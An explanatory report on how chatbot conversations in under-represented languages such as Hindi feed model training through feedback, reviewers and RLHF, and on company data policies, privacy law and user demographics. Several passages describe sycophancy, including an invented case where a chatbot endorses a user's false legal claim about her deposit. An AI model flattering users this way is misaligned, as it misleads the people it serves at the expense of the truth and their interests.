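# Training AI on Conversations in Under-represented Languages: Data, Feedback and Effects on Model Behaviour

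## How a conversation can become training data

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs trained to predict what comes next in a text. Developers build these models in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, using example replies and judgements about which replies are better. A common way to use those judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Users' conversations can also become training data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from users as a source of training data, along with public web pages and data from partners. Most consumer services may train on conversations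 unless the user opts out in the settings.

Hundreds of millions of people now write to chatbots mainly in languages other than English. Many of these languages are under-represented, meaning their share of training data is far below their share of speakers or users. For example, about 4% of the world's people speak Bengali, but it accounts for under 0.5% of web content, according to *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026). The paper also compares the 30 billion Bengali tokens (the word fragments that models process) in one Indian corpus with about 2 trillion English tokens in another collection. The ratio is 67 to 1, but it indicates only the order of magnitude because the two corpora are unrelated.

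Hindi's share of the web is harder to estimate. W3Techs, in *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by web panels* (2026), found Hindi on less than 0.1% of the websites whose language it could identify. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that Hindi accounts for 3.77% of all web pages and 0.75% on the most visited sites. The gap between the two surveys is large, even allowing for the fact that one counts sites and the other counts pages. All three figures are below the share of the world's people who speak Hindi, which is roughly 7.5%.

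Researchers often group languages into resource tiers by how much text exists for them. The best-known scheme, which Joshi and colleagues published in 2020, has six classes, from "left-behinds" to "winners", and Roy and Roy place Bengali somewhere in the middle. They describe a cycle in which more text makes better models, better models attract more users and investment, and these in turn produce more text. Conversations could break that cycle, because Hindi speakers now produce new text whenever they ask a chatbot for something in Hindi, but they could also reinforce it if the people who already use chatbots most keep supplying most of the conversations. No public study has traced the whole process from chats in a new market to changes in a frontier model.

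### The routes from a chat to a later model

Asha, an invented user, rents a flat in Lucknow and wants her deposit back. She asks a chatbot for advice in Hindi typed in Latin letters, mixed with English words such as "landlord" and "legal notice". Moving between languages like this is called code-switching. The chatbot gives a long answer in formal Hindi. Asha asks for a simpler one, written the way she writes, and gets a short reply that mixes the two languages. She then says the landlord surely owes her double the deposit by law. This is wrong, but the chatbot agrees, and she taps the thumbs-up. The service stores all of this as a chat log.

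A developer could train a model to imitate the log by raising the probability it assigns to each word given the words before it. Asha's messages would help the model learn how people in her city type. The replies are more of a problem because an earlier model wrote them. A model that imitates them would learn the stiff Hindi and bad legal advice along with the good second answer. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations, but does not specify how much of that training is imitation.

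The developer can also discard the replies and keep only the user's messages. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, did this at Meta with WildChat, a public set of over a million ChatGPT conversations, and had a Llama model write fresh replies. Used this way, Asha's log supplies prompts for training, but the judgement of what counts as a good answer has to come from elsewhere. In one of their two methods, an automatic scorer ranked 64 candidate replies to each prompt, taking into account a summary of the user's past preferences, and the best and worst replies formed a training pair. The real prompts were more varied than those in two widely used sets of annotated feedback, though only slightly more than those in the second. On a measure of how far apart prompts are in meaning, WildChat scored 0.865, against 0.751 and 0.848 for the other two.

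Asha's request for a simpler answer is implicit feedback, a judgement that a developer infers from what the user does next. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort WildChat's user messages and found that 26.51% were renewed attempts at a request that included some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, such renewed attempts made up 83.15% of user messages. To create training data from them, the researchers asked the model to revise its earlier reply to address the complaint, then marked the revision as preferred to the original. They discarded any revision that their scorer rated below the original. Asha's request would yield a useful pair, with a short mixed-language answer ranked above a long formal one, provided that the scorer could judge mixed Hindi and English.

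The thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals that steer ChatGPT's training in April 2025. A thumb rates a single reply, but some services also show two replies and ask which is better, which produces a comparison directly. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* notes that some applications use these choices for training and others only to evaluate models. At OpenAI, rating a reply may make the whole conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out. Asha may have liked the plain language or the false good news about her deposit, and the log doesn't record which.

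Conversations can also become training data through paid reviewers. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A reviewer would probably catch the legal error that Asha rewarded, but might also "correct" her mixed Hindi into textbook Hindi. This route replaces the user's judgement with an employee's. It is important because, according to Lambert, professional workforces currently generate the datasets for the most popular models.

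Finally, Asha's chat can influence which model the company releases, even if no model is trained on it. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. If a candidate writes worse Hindi but other users prefer it, it may still score better on average. Outside rankings have the same weakness. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, visitors vote between replies from two anonymous models. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) sampled 600 conversations from an older release of the site's logs. English accounted for 76.3% of them, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. One conversation was in Hindi, whereas a sample that matched internet users would have included about 29.

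### Reward models and RLHF

Several of these routes produce preference pairs: two replies to one prompt, with a mark for the one that somebody preferred. A reward model turns a large collection of pairs into a scoring rule. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer, so that it outputs a single number, the reward r, for a given prompt and reply. The Bradley–Terry rule connects the scores to people's choices:

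P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If reply A scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and with a 3-point lead it rises to 95%. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* notes that adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which raises the score of each preferred reply relative to the one it was compared with.

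This rule does not record who made each choice. Each reply to a given prompt has one score, and disagreement between people counts as noise around it. Yet Jin and colleagues found that, among 5,000 WildChat users, 49.9% leaned towards expansive answers and 36.0% towards concise ones, with the rest showing no clear preference. If everyone with a preference cast one vote between a long reply and a short one, the long reply would win 58% of the votes, and a reward model that fitted those votes exactly would score it 0.33 higher than the short one.

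In RLHF the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Unchecked, this would push the model towards whichever reply scores highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and preserves variety in the replies. They also give the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, which Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, derives step by step:

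new policy ∝ old policy × exp(reward / β)

A policy is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible replies. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication one rescales the results to add up to 1.

A small β means strong optimisation, which can make the new model give the reply preferred by a modest majority almost every time. Suppose the old model gives the long and the short reply equally often. With β = 1, the new model gives the long one 58% of the time, which exactly matches the vote. With β = 0.1, the figure is 96%. With β = 0.01, the chance of the short reply is about 1 in 150 trillion.

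Jin and colleagues used β = 0.01 in one of their two methods, but their model didn't necessarily lose all its variety. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, they stopped training early, and their scorer took each user's tastes into account, which a standard reward model doesn't do. The arithmetic also applies to the method of Rafailov and colleagues, which trains directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model and aims at the same optimum.

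The "old policy" part of the formula matters a lot for under-represented languages because feedback mostly selects among things a model can already write. If the old model writes the sort of reply Asha wants only once in a thousand attempts, a high reward could in principle make that reply more likely, but only if the reply comes up during training. In 64 independent attempts at a prompt, the model would fail to produce it 94% of the time.

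### Speakers, users, messages and weight

It is tempting to reason that a language with many new users must gain influence over the model. That runs together four different quantities.

| Share of | What it measures | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speakers | People who know the language | About 7.5% of the world's people |
| Users | People who use the service and speak the language | 4.8% of internet users, a rough stand-in for chatbot users |
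| Messages | What people write in the language | 1 of 600 conversations in the Arena sample |
| Weight in training | How strongly data in the language moves the model | Not public |

People use a chatbot only if they have an internet connection and a reason to try one. Users who speak Hindi may still write in English, especially if the replies are better in English. Messages are also hard to count by language, because software that labels languages might label Asha's chat as Hindi, English or something else.

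Developers filter conversation logs, sample some languages more heavily than others and decide how much each reward signal counts. These choices determine how much weight a conversation carries in training, and they are the least visible part of the process. OpenAI acknowledges that the relative weighting of its signals shapes the final behaviour, but it does not publish the weights. A language's measured share of the data also depends on the unit of counting. Roy and Roy give the example of the phrase "list index out of range", which takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali, so counting tokens makes Bengali's share look larger without adding any content. The dominant user group, meaning the users whose conversations and feedback carry the most weight in training, is therefore not necessarily the largest.

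### What might happen to the model

Three outcomes are worth testing for, and a toy example shows how they differ. Suppose that 60% of people who write in English prefer long replies, that 80% of people who write in Hindi prefer short ones, and that the reward model's scores don't depend on the language of the prompt.

If Hindi supplies 10% of the comparisons, people choose the long reply in 56% of the pooled comparisons. A model strongly optimised on these choices then gives nearly everyone long replies, including the Hindi writers, most of whom dislike them. In this case, the new conversations reinforce the dominant preference.

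Behaviour may instead come to differ by language. A real reward model takes the prompt as input, including the language it is written in. With enough Hindi comparisons, it could learn to score short replies higher after Hindi prompts and long ones higher after English prompts. Replies in each language would then suit most of its writers. The fifth of Hindi writers who like long replies would still not get the replies they prefer, and neither would people like Asha if the model treats mixed Hindi as English.

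The remaining possibility is that one majority replaces another. If the reward model ignores language and Hindi's share of the comparisons grows, the pooled vote flips once that share passes 25%. This happens long before Hindi writers outnumber the others, because in this example they agree with each other more. With β = 0.01, a rise from 20% to 30% takes the model from almost always giving the long reply to almost never giving it. English writers now get short replies whether they like them or not, and the model's replies are no more varied than before.

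Any of these outcomes can come with sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or their own interests. If people in every language tend to reward replies like the one that told Asha she was right, more feedback from more countries would strengthen sycophancy everywhere.

A model can also become more fluent in a language without fitting its speakers' values any better. OpenAI says it may generate synthetic multilingual examples and use synthetic data where real data is sparse. That could make a model's Hindi much smoother without any Hindi speaker judging what makes a good answer. Translated tests can miss the difference. Zahra and colleagues cite an analysis of Global MMLU, a multilingual version of a standard knowledge test, in which 84.9% of the geographic questions concerned North America or Europe. A model could answer all of those in flawless Hindi and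 still handle Asha's dispute as if she rented in the United States.

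## What company policies and leaked documents show

A company's terms limit whose conversations it can use to train its models. Companies spread these terms across privacy policies, help pages and settings screens, and change them often.

### Six US developers in 2025

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the terms of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford team started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links to narrower policies and help pages. They also opened an account with each chatbot to find documents linked from its sign-up screens or settings. This gave them 28 documents, six from OpenAI.

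The team coded the documents by hand, sorting each passage under shared headings, such as what data a company collects and how long it keeps it. They based the headings mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which all six companies must follow for customers in California. They took a few more from the EU's data protection law and added new ones for AI training. A second team member checked each person's coding.

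King and colleagues concluded that all six companies train on users' chats by default, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed the practice and offered an opt-out. Google and Meta wrote only that they could use chats this way. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, which said that Amazon might keep users' interactions to develop its services, "including AI models". The paper's text includes Amazon among the six, but its summary table lists Amazon's default as "not specified". The text and table are also inconsistent about whether Google offered a clear opt-out.

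All six companies appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Google kept ordinary chats for 18 months by default, while Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some of theirs without a time limit. Long retention gives a company more chances to use a conversation. It could still use chats from a market that opened in 2025 to train a model several generations later.

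Rules for teenagers varied more. Anthropic did not accept users under 18. Microsoft accepted them but did not train on their chats, and Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI let teenagers open accounts and did not say that they treated teenagers' chats differently, so King and colleagues inferred that these companies probably train on those chats by default.

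King and colleagues also found that companies typically left business customers' data out of training unless the customer opted in, whereas individuals had to find a setting and switch it off. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which the researchers criticise as an appeal to guilt.

### The terms in late 2026

Some of these findings are already out of date. In May 2025, Microsoft did not train on the contents of files uploaded to its chatbot, Copilot, but by August 2026 it was training on uploaded images and files after removing identifying details. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describe the current settings for ChatGPT and Claude. For Meta AI, the table below relies on the older Stanford study.

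| Service | Source and date | Trains on personal accounts by default? | Exempt from training | What opting out does not stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI, November 2026 | Yes | Business, education and healthcare workspaces; the API; temporary chats | Use of conversations in which the user rates a reply; use of some cybersecurity sessions |
| Claude | Anthropic, August 2026 | Users choose, at sign-up or in a pop-up | Work, government and education accounts; the API; incognito chats | Use of rated conversations; use of chats flagged for safety review |
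| Gemini | Google, October 2026 | Yes for adults, as of March 2025 | Temporary chats; different terms may cover work and school accounts | Use of chats sent with feedback; creation of anonymised data |
| Copilot | Microsoft, August 2026 | Yes, except in six countries | Organisations' accounts; Copilot inside Microsoft 365 apps; signed-out users; under-18s | Human review |
| Meta AI | King and colleagues, May 2025 | Yes | Private messages on Meta's other services | No clear opt-out |

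Other companies use the API to build a model into their own products. The API's exemption from default training could matter a lot in new markets. If an Indian bank builds a Hindi assistant on OpenAI's API, OpenAI does not train on the bank's customers' conversations unless the bank agrees to share them.

OpenAI names Free, Plus and Pro as personal plans on which training is on by default. It does not name Go, the cheaper plan that it has given away in India, but it reserves the right to train on content from its services for individuals, which would include Go. People who use ChatGPT without signing in have to turn training off in each browser they use.

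Users lose more by opting out of training on some services than on others. ChatGPT users who switch off training keep their chat history. In Gemini, a single setting called "Keep activity" controls both training and chat history. If a user turns it off, Google stops training on new chats, but those chats also disappear from the user's history and Gemini loses access to services such as Google Workspace. Someone who relies on Gemini to search their email has a strong reason to leave the setting on, whatever they think about training.

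Gemini's opt-out has limits too. With the setting off, Google still stores chats for 72 hours. If the user sends feedback during that time, Google may also collect up to the last 24 hours of their chats and use them to improve its models. Once a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, along with related data including the user's language and location, even if the user deletes their activity. Google could therefore count how many reviewed chats came from Hindi speakers in India, though it doesn't publish such figures.

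Anthropic made the largest recent change. Until 2025, it trained on Claude chats only if users opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. King and colleagues count this as training by default, while Anthropic describes it as giving users a choice. The difference could affect whose chats remain in the data, because a mandatory screen reaches people who would never open the settings. Their choice also depends on how well they understand the screen.

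Users who agree to let Anthropic train on their chats also let it keep new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days. They can change their minds later, but their data stays in models already trained and in training runs already under way, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* Users still had this choice after Anthropic revised its terms in July 2026, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

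In July 2024, users of the social network X discovered a setting, on by default, that allowed Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to be trained on their public posts and their conversations with it. The Chinese company DeepSeek also reserved the right to train on users' prompts when its app became popular in January 2025, and it stored the data in China. It added an opt-out that spring, during an inspection by South Korea's privacy regulator. Both companies may have changed their terms since.

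### Countries left out of training

In August 2026, Microsoft did not train its generative models on data from Copilot users in Brazil, China (apart from Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. Microsoft did not exclude India, so chats from there were eligible for training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google list no excluded countries in their explanations of their training settings.

Office Watch's *Is Microsoft using your data to train Copilot AI* reproduces an earlier version of Microsoft's list of excluded countries. It had 39 countries, including every EU member state, the United Kingdom and Canada. Microsoft had promised in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* not to train on consumer data from the European Economic Area "until further notice". It has since removed 33 countries from the list, 32 of them in Europe, plus Canada. If Microsoft now trains on data from the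 countries it removed, Copilot can learn from Estonian chats in Estonia but not from Hausa chats in Nigeria.

This fits badly with what Microsoft tells users, which is that training on more diverse conversations helps its models serve regional languages and cultures better. Nigeria alone has several hundred languages, and few of them have much text online. Microsoft attributes its gradual expansion to local privacy laws and a wish to get things right for consumers, but it doesn't explain its reasons for individual countries.

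The exclusion also depends on location rather than language, so Microsoft can still train on the chats of a Vietnamese speaker in California. Any conversational Vietnamese that Copilot learns this way would come from emigrants and their children, who may mix in more English and ask about American schools and taxes. Counting the training data by language would not show that it lacked chats from people in Vietnam.

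### What the law requires in India and Nigeria

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent for most commercial uses of personal data. Consent must be free, specific, informed and given through "a clear affirmative action". A setting that is on by default would probably not meet that standard. The Act allows some uses without consent, including where a person volunteers data for a stated purpose and does not object. A company could argue that this exception covers using the data to answer a person's question, but it would be harder to argue that it covers training future models.

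The Act also requires a company that asks for consent to let people read the request in English or any of the 22 languages listed in a schedule to India's constitution. These include Hindi and Bengali, but not Bhojpuri, which has around 50 million speakers. A company also needs a parent's verifiable consent to process the data of anyone under 18. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13, so this could remove many Indian teenagers' chats from training.

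The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies until May 2027 to comply, so none of these duties applies yet. If people consented before then, a company can keep using their data after sending them a notice, unless they withdraw consent. Most of the years when chatbots spread fastest in India will therefore fall before the law takes effect.

Nigeria's Data Protection Act, also from 2023, is less restrictive, allowing companies to process personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". European law also recognises this ground, and Google cites it for using European users' chats to improve its models. The interest must not override the user's rights, and the user must be able to reasonably expect the use. If a company relies on consent instead, it cannot treat a user's silence as consent.

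Nigerian law seems to leave more room for training on conversations by default than Indian law will, yet Microsoft excludes Nigeria from this training and not India. The wording of the two laws therefore cannot explain Microsoft's list. Enforcement might explain it, since the main duties under India's law have not yet taken effect, while Nigeria's regulator has been fining companies under its Act.

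### Project Lily

Policies are vague about what human reviewers do with chats, but a leak in September 2026 revealed some details about ChatGPT. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations, then rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Cox had seen internal documents and some of the prompts. The contractors could see whole conversations but not usernames.

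According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), reviewers check whether ChatGPT answered the question and mark down "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy. Sycophancy had led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. The chatbot must not pretend to have a human life, for instance by starting a sentence with "as a chef, I like to". One reviewer called the work "very rote" and complained that the rules kept changing and often conflicted. The work reportedly paid more than $50 an hour.

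Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. In Asha's case, a reviewer might object to the chatbot's flattering tone without knowing that the chatbot got the law on deposits wrong. Other teams may check facts, but her conversation would also have to reach one of them, and someone there would need to know Indian tenancy law.

It is unclear which languages the reviewers cover. Several of their criteria depend heavily on language. Hindi, for example, has three words for "you", and the wrong one can sound rude or too formal. A reviewer reading an English translation would miss this, but could still notice too many emojis. The pay suggests that reviewers are recruited in rich countries, but this is weak evidence about which languages they cover, because many people in those countries speak Hindi or Vietnamese.

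The leaked details do not show whether Project Lily gives under-represented languages better feedback than thumbs-up ratings do. It could if OpenAI samples conversations in proportion to use and hires reviewers who speak those languages. If most reviewers read only English, OpenAI would be correcting flattery mainly in English and relying on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language carries over to replies in another.

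OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a conversation, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Reviewers may also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, such as hobbies and background, according to Tech Times UK. The summary could help a reviewer judge whether a reply suited someone in Lucknow, but it makes the person easier to identify. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

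Two ChatGPT users soon filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about their privacy by letting outside companies review conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). In October 2026 another proposed class action accused OpenAI of training on children's data without valid consent (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*). These are allegations, but the cases could force OpenAI to disclose how it selects conversations.

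Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data is responsible for informing users. OpenAI does tell users that authorised staff and service providers may see their content, but a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably do not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

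### Whose chats remain

Defaults and exemptions change the mix of conversations before any engineer selects data. Company terms document some of the steps, while others are inferences.

| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Business accounts and API traffic mostly drop out | Documented in company terms |
| Personal chats stay in unless the user acts | Documented for ChatGPT and Copilot |
| Chats from six countries drop out of Copilot's training data | Documented in Microsoft's terms |
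| Most people leave the setting as they found it | Inferred from research on defaults |
| People opt out less when a company explains the setting poorly in their language | Inferred |
| New markets have a smaller share of business accounts | Inferred |

King and colleagues cite long-standing research showing that most people keep default settings, especially when the effects are invisible. They also note that privacy policies make little allowance for readers' education or native language. It is reasonable to expect fewer opt-outs among people who cannot easily read the explanation, but the companies do not publish opt-out rates by language, so outsiders cannot check this.

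Excluding business accounts and people who opt out could increase an under-represented language's share of the training data. In an invented example, a service has 900 conversations in English and 100 in Hindi. Business accounts produce 40% of the English conversations and 10% of the Hindi ones, so excluding them leaves 540 and 90. If people who opted out produced 20% of the remaining English conversations and 10% of the remaining Hindi ones, the company can train on 432 in English and 81 in Hindi. Hindi's share rises from 10% to 16% because both exclusions remove a smaller proportion of Hindi conversations than of English ones.

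The Hindi conversations that remain are not typical of how people use Hindi. Those from companies and government offices would mostly be missing, so the training data would include many chats from students and job-seekers but few from accountants. Asha's chat is included if she uses a free personal account, but excluded by default if she asks the same question from her employer's ChatGPT Business account.

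If ChatGPT users who have opted out of training rate a response, the conversation can still be used for training. The data from opted-out users therefore comes only from those who liked or disliked something enough to rate it, and leaves out those who put up with stiff Hindi without giving a rating.

India's new law could reverse the effect. If companies had to ask Indian users to opt in to training, and only 20% of Hindi writers with personal accounts agreed, the 90 eligible conversations in the example would shrink to 18. Hindi's share would fall to 4%, well below where it started. Because people are reluctant to change their settings, chats that are now included by default would be left out. A law that gives Hindi speakers more control over their data may therefore leave them with less influence over the model, unless companies persuade them to take part or pay people to write and judge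 Hindi conversations.

### Permission and actual use

King and colleagues read the word "may" in company policies as a sign that training takes place. They conclude that a company is training on its users' conversations unless it explicitly rules this out. That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it is too strong to use as evidence about how models change, because a company can reserve the right to train on conversations and then do so rarely or not at all.

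OpenAI and Microsoft go further than "may" and state that they train on users' conversations, but neither says how many it uses. The same terms could cover training on a billion chats or using a few thousand to fix a single fault. King and colleagues expected California's training-data transparency law, in force since January 2026, to have little effect because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

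Hidden data filtering could exclude a larger share of chats in under-represented languages, even where the terms treat all users alike. OpenAI and Anthropic try to reduce the personal information in training data. If their filters cannot reliably find names and addresses in Hindi typed in Latin letters, a cautious engineer might discard those chats altogether. A quality filter built around English could also remove them. No published evidence shows whether either happens.

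A policy that excludes a country's conversations from training is more informative than one that permits their use, because it sets the amount used at zero. If Microsoft has followed its terms, Copilot's models have learned nothing from conversations in Nigeria while the exclusion has been in force. The terms permit training on conversations in India, but permission alone doesn't show how much those conversations have influenced the models, if at all.

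## Who the new users are and which languages they write in

A company allowed to train on chats from India or Uzbekistan gets Hindi or Uzbek data from them only if people there use its chatbot and write in those languages. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI Signals, a series of statistics OpenAI publishes about ChatGPT. They cover personal accounts but not business accounts, which OpenAI excludes from training by default.

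### ChatGPT's users by language

According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English. The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users between July 2023 and June 2026. User numbers grew fastest in percentage terms in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

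OpenAI counts adults who sent a message in the seven days before the start of each month, and assigns each of them the language they write in most often, even if they use it for less than half of their messages. Someone who writes 40% of their messages in English, 35% in Hindi and 25% in Punjabi counts as an English user. A person who sends one message a week counts as much as a person who sends a hundred.

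This makes it hard to infer shares of text from shares of users. Imagine a million people who each send six messages in English for every four in Hindi. OpenAI would count a million English users and no Hindi users, although 40% of the messages are in Hindi. If they switched to six in Hindi for every four in English, OpenAI would count them all as Hindi users, although Hindi's share of the messages would have risen only from 40% to 60%.

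Fast relative growth can also start from a very small base. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A language whose share of a billion users grew tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, would have 1 million users, while one whose share grew by a fifth, from 10% to 12%, would have 120 million.

OpenAI ranked only languages with at least 1 million active users, so Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese, which appear in the ranking, each have at least that many. A million users could produce a large amount of Burmese text, but if Burmese is close to the minimum, a developer who sampled users at random would find about one Burmese writer in a thousand.

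Hindi is not among the three leading languages, even though India was OpenAI's second-largest market in February 2026, with over 100 million weekly users, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. Many Indians probably write mainly in English, and the rest divide their messages among Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and other languages. Software may also label Hindi typed in Latin letters as English. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these matters. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) charts usage by topic, region, age and type of first name, but not by language.

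### Who uses ChatGPT in India

Young adults send a disproportionate share of ChatGPT messages in India. According to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), users aged 18 to 24 send just under half of the country's messages, compared with about a third worldwide. Those aged 18 to 34 send about 80% of India's messages. Ages are self-reported.

OpenAI calls this broadly consistent with India's young population, 40% of which is under 25. That 40% includes children, however, while OpenAI's age groups begin at 18. If people under 25 were spread evenly across the ages, those aged 18 to 24 would make up about 11% of the population and 16% of adults. On that estimate, they send roughly three times their proportionate share of messages.

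In India, a little under 60% of users have typically masculine first names and a little over 40% have typically feminine ones, according to a dataset that links names to gender. This gender gap narrowed over the year before the report. Worldwide, users with typically feminine names send slightly more than half of the messages.

About 35% of Indian messages concern work, compared with 30% worldwide, and Indians ask about coding at nearly three times the rate of the median country. Coding makes up the largest share of paying users' messages in Telangana, Karnataka and Tamil Nadu. The main languages of these southern states are Telugu, Kannada and Tamil, so heavy use there does not necessarily produce Hindi text.

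The report does not break usage down by language, so it is unclear whether the students who dominate Indian usage write in English while older users write in Hindi, or whether Hindi users are just as young. If they are, a reward model trained on Hindi feedback could reflect the tastes of Hindi-speaking students. If their parents prefer a more formal style, more feedback from the students would not help the parents.

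OpenAI reports that the share of messages from people over 35 rose in nearly every country over the past year. Training data from 2025 would therefore come from a younger group of users than data from 2026, even if the languages stayed the same.

### The free offers in India

In November 2025, OpenAI began giving people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go. Google had recently started to offer its AI tools through Reliance Jio, India's largest mobile operator. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had done the same through Airtel, the second largest. These two offers went to mobile customers, so they reached people who were already online.

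In the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians*, Tarun Pathak, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, suggested two motives for the offers. He said the companies wanted to get Indians "hooked" before asking them to pay, and that even if only 5% of free users subscribed, that would be a significant number. He also argued that first-hand data from such a diverse country would improve the companies' models. The article described India as a chance to enlist millions of people to train AI. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity did not respond to the BBC's questions.

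OpenAI and Google tell users that their conversations may help improve models, but this does not explain why the companies gave subscriptions away. OpenAI did not need the offer to obtain Indian conversations, because people on its free plan were already supplying them under the same default.

ChatGPT Go could still increase the amount of data per person. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that at its launch in August 2025, Go cost ₹399 a month and allowed ten times as many messages as the free plan, along with image generation and file uploads. A student with higher limits can keep correcting the chatbot instead of giving up for the day, and these corrections are a rich source of implicit feedback.

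OpenAI's next steps fit the commercial motive better. In August 2026 it announced ads for Free and Go users in India to diversify its revenue before selling shares to the public, according to Prokerala. The free subscriptions began on 4 November 2025 and renew after a year at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). OpenAI has reportedly offered some subscribers who tried to cancel a price of ₹99 a month for three months. Kanchwala notes that OpenAI has not said whether this is a retention tactic, a test or a regional promotion.

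The evidence supports the claim that the free-year offers can produce training data, but not that this was their main purpose. A company that cared only about data could have extended the free year. But subscribers who stay and pay also keep supplying conversations, so the two motives, collecting data and gaining paying subscribers, are difficult to separate.

The end of the free year could also change who supplies the data. People who cancel can return to the free plan, but they may write less because its limits are lower. Those who pay are more likely to have money to spare or to need the chatbot for work. It is too early to know how many will stay.

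### The public research logs

Outside researchers can't read the chats that companies store, so they often study two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each contains about a million real conversations.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in exchange for permission to publish the chats. The researchers hosted the service on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and demonstrations. Visitors needed no account, but had to agree to the terms and then confirm that the researchers could publish their data. The service collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024.

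*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) contains conversations collected between April and August 2023 on the website that hosts Chatbot Arena. Visitors could use 25 models for free, one at a time or two side by side. The researchers published rankings of the models to keep people interested. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model.

Zhao and colleagues compared the languages in the two collections by counting turns, each consisting of a user's message and the reply.

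| Language | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 52.94% | 78.00% |
| Chinese | 13.38% | 2.46% |
| Russian | 11.61% | 2.77% |
| French | 3.42% | 1.52% |
| Spanish | 2.66% | 2.38% |
| German | 1.30% | 1.54% |
| All others | 14.69% | 11.34% |

WildChat looks more multilingual, but its mix of languages differs from ChatGPT's. Spanish is the most common language after English on ChatGPT but makes up under 3% of WildChat. Chinese and Russian are far more common in WildChat, probably because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia and WildChat's site let people there use it free and without an account. India is not among the nine places that Zhao and colleagues list as the main sources of users. Canada, the smallest of the nine, supplied 1.89% of users.

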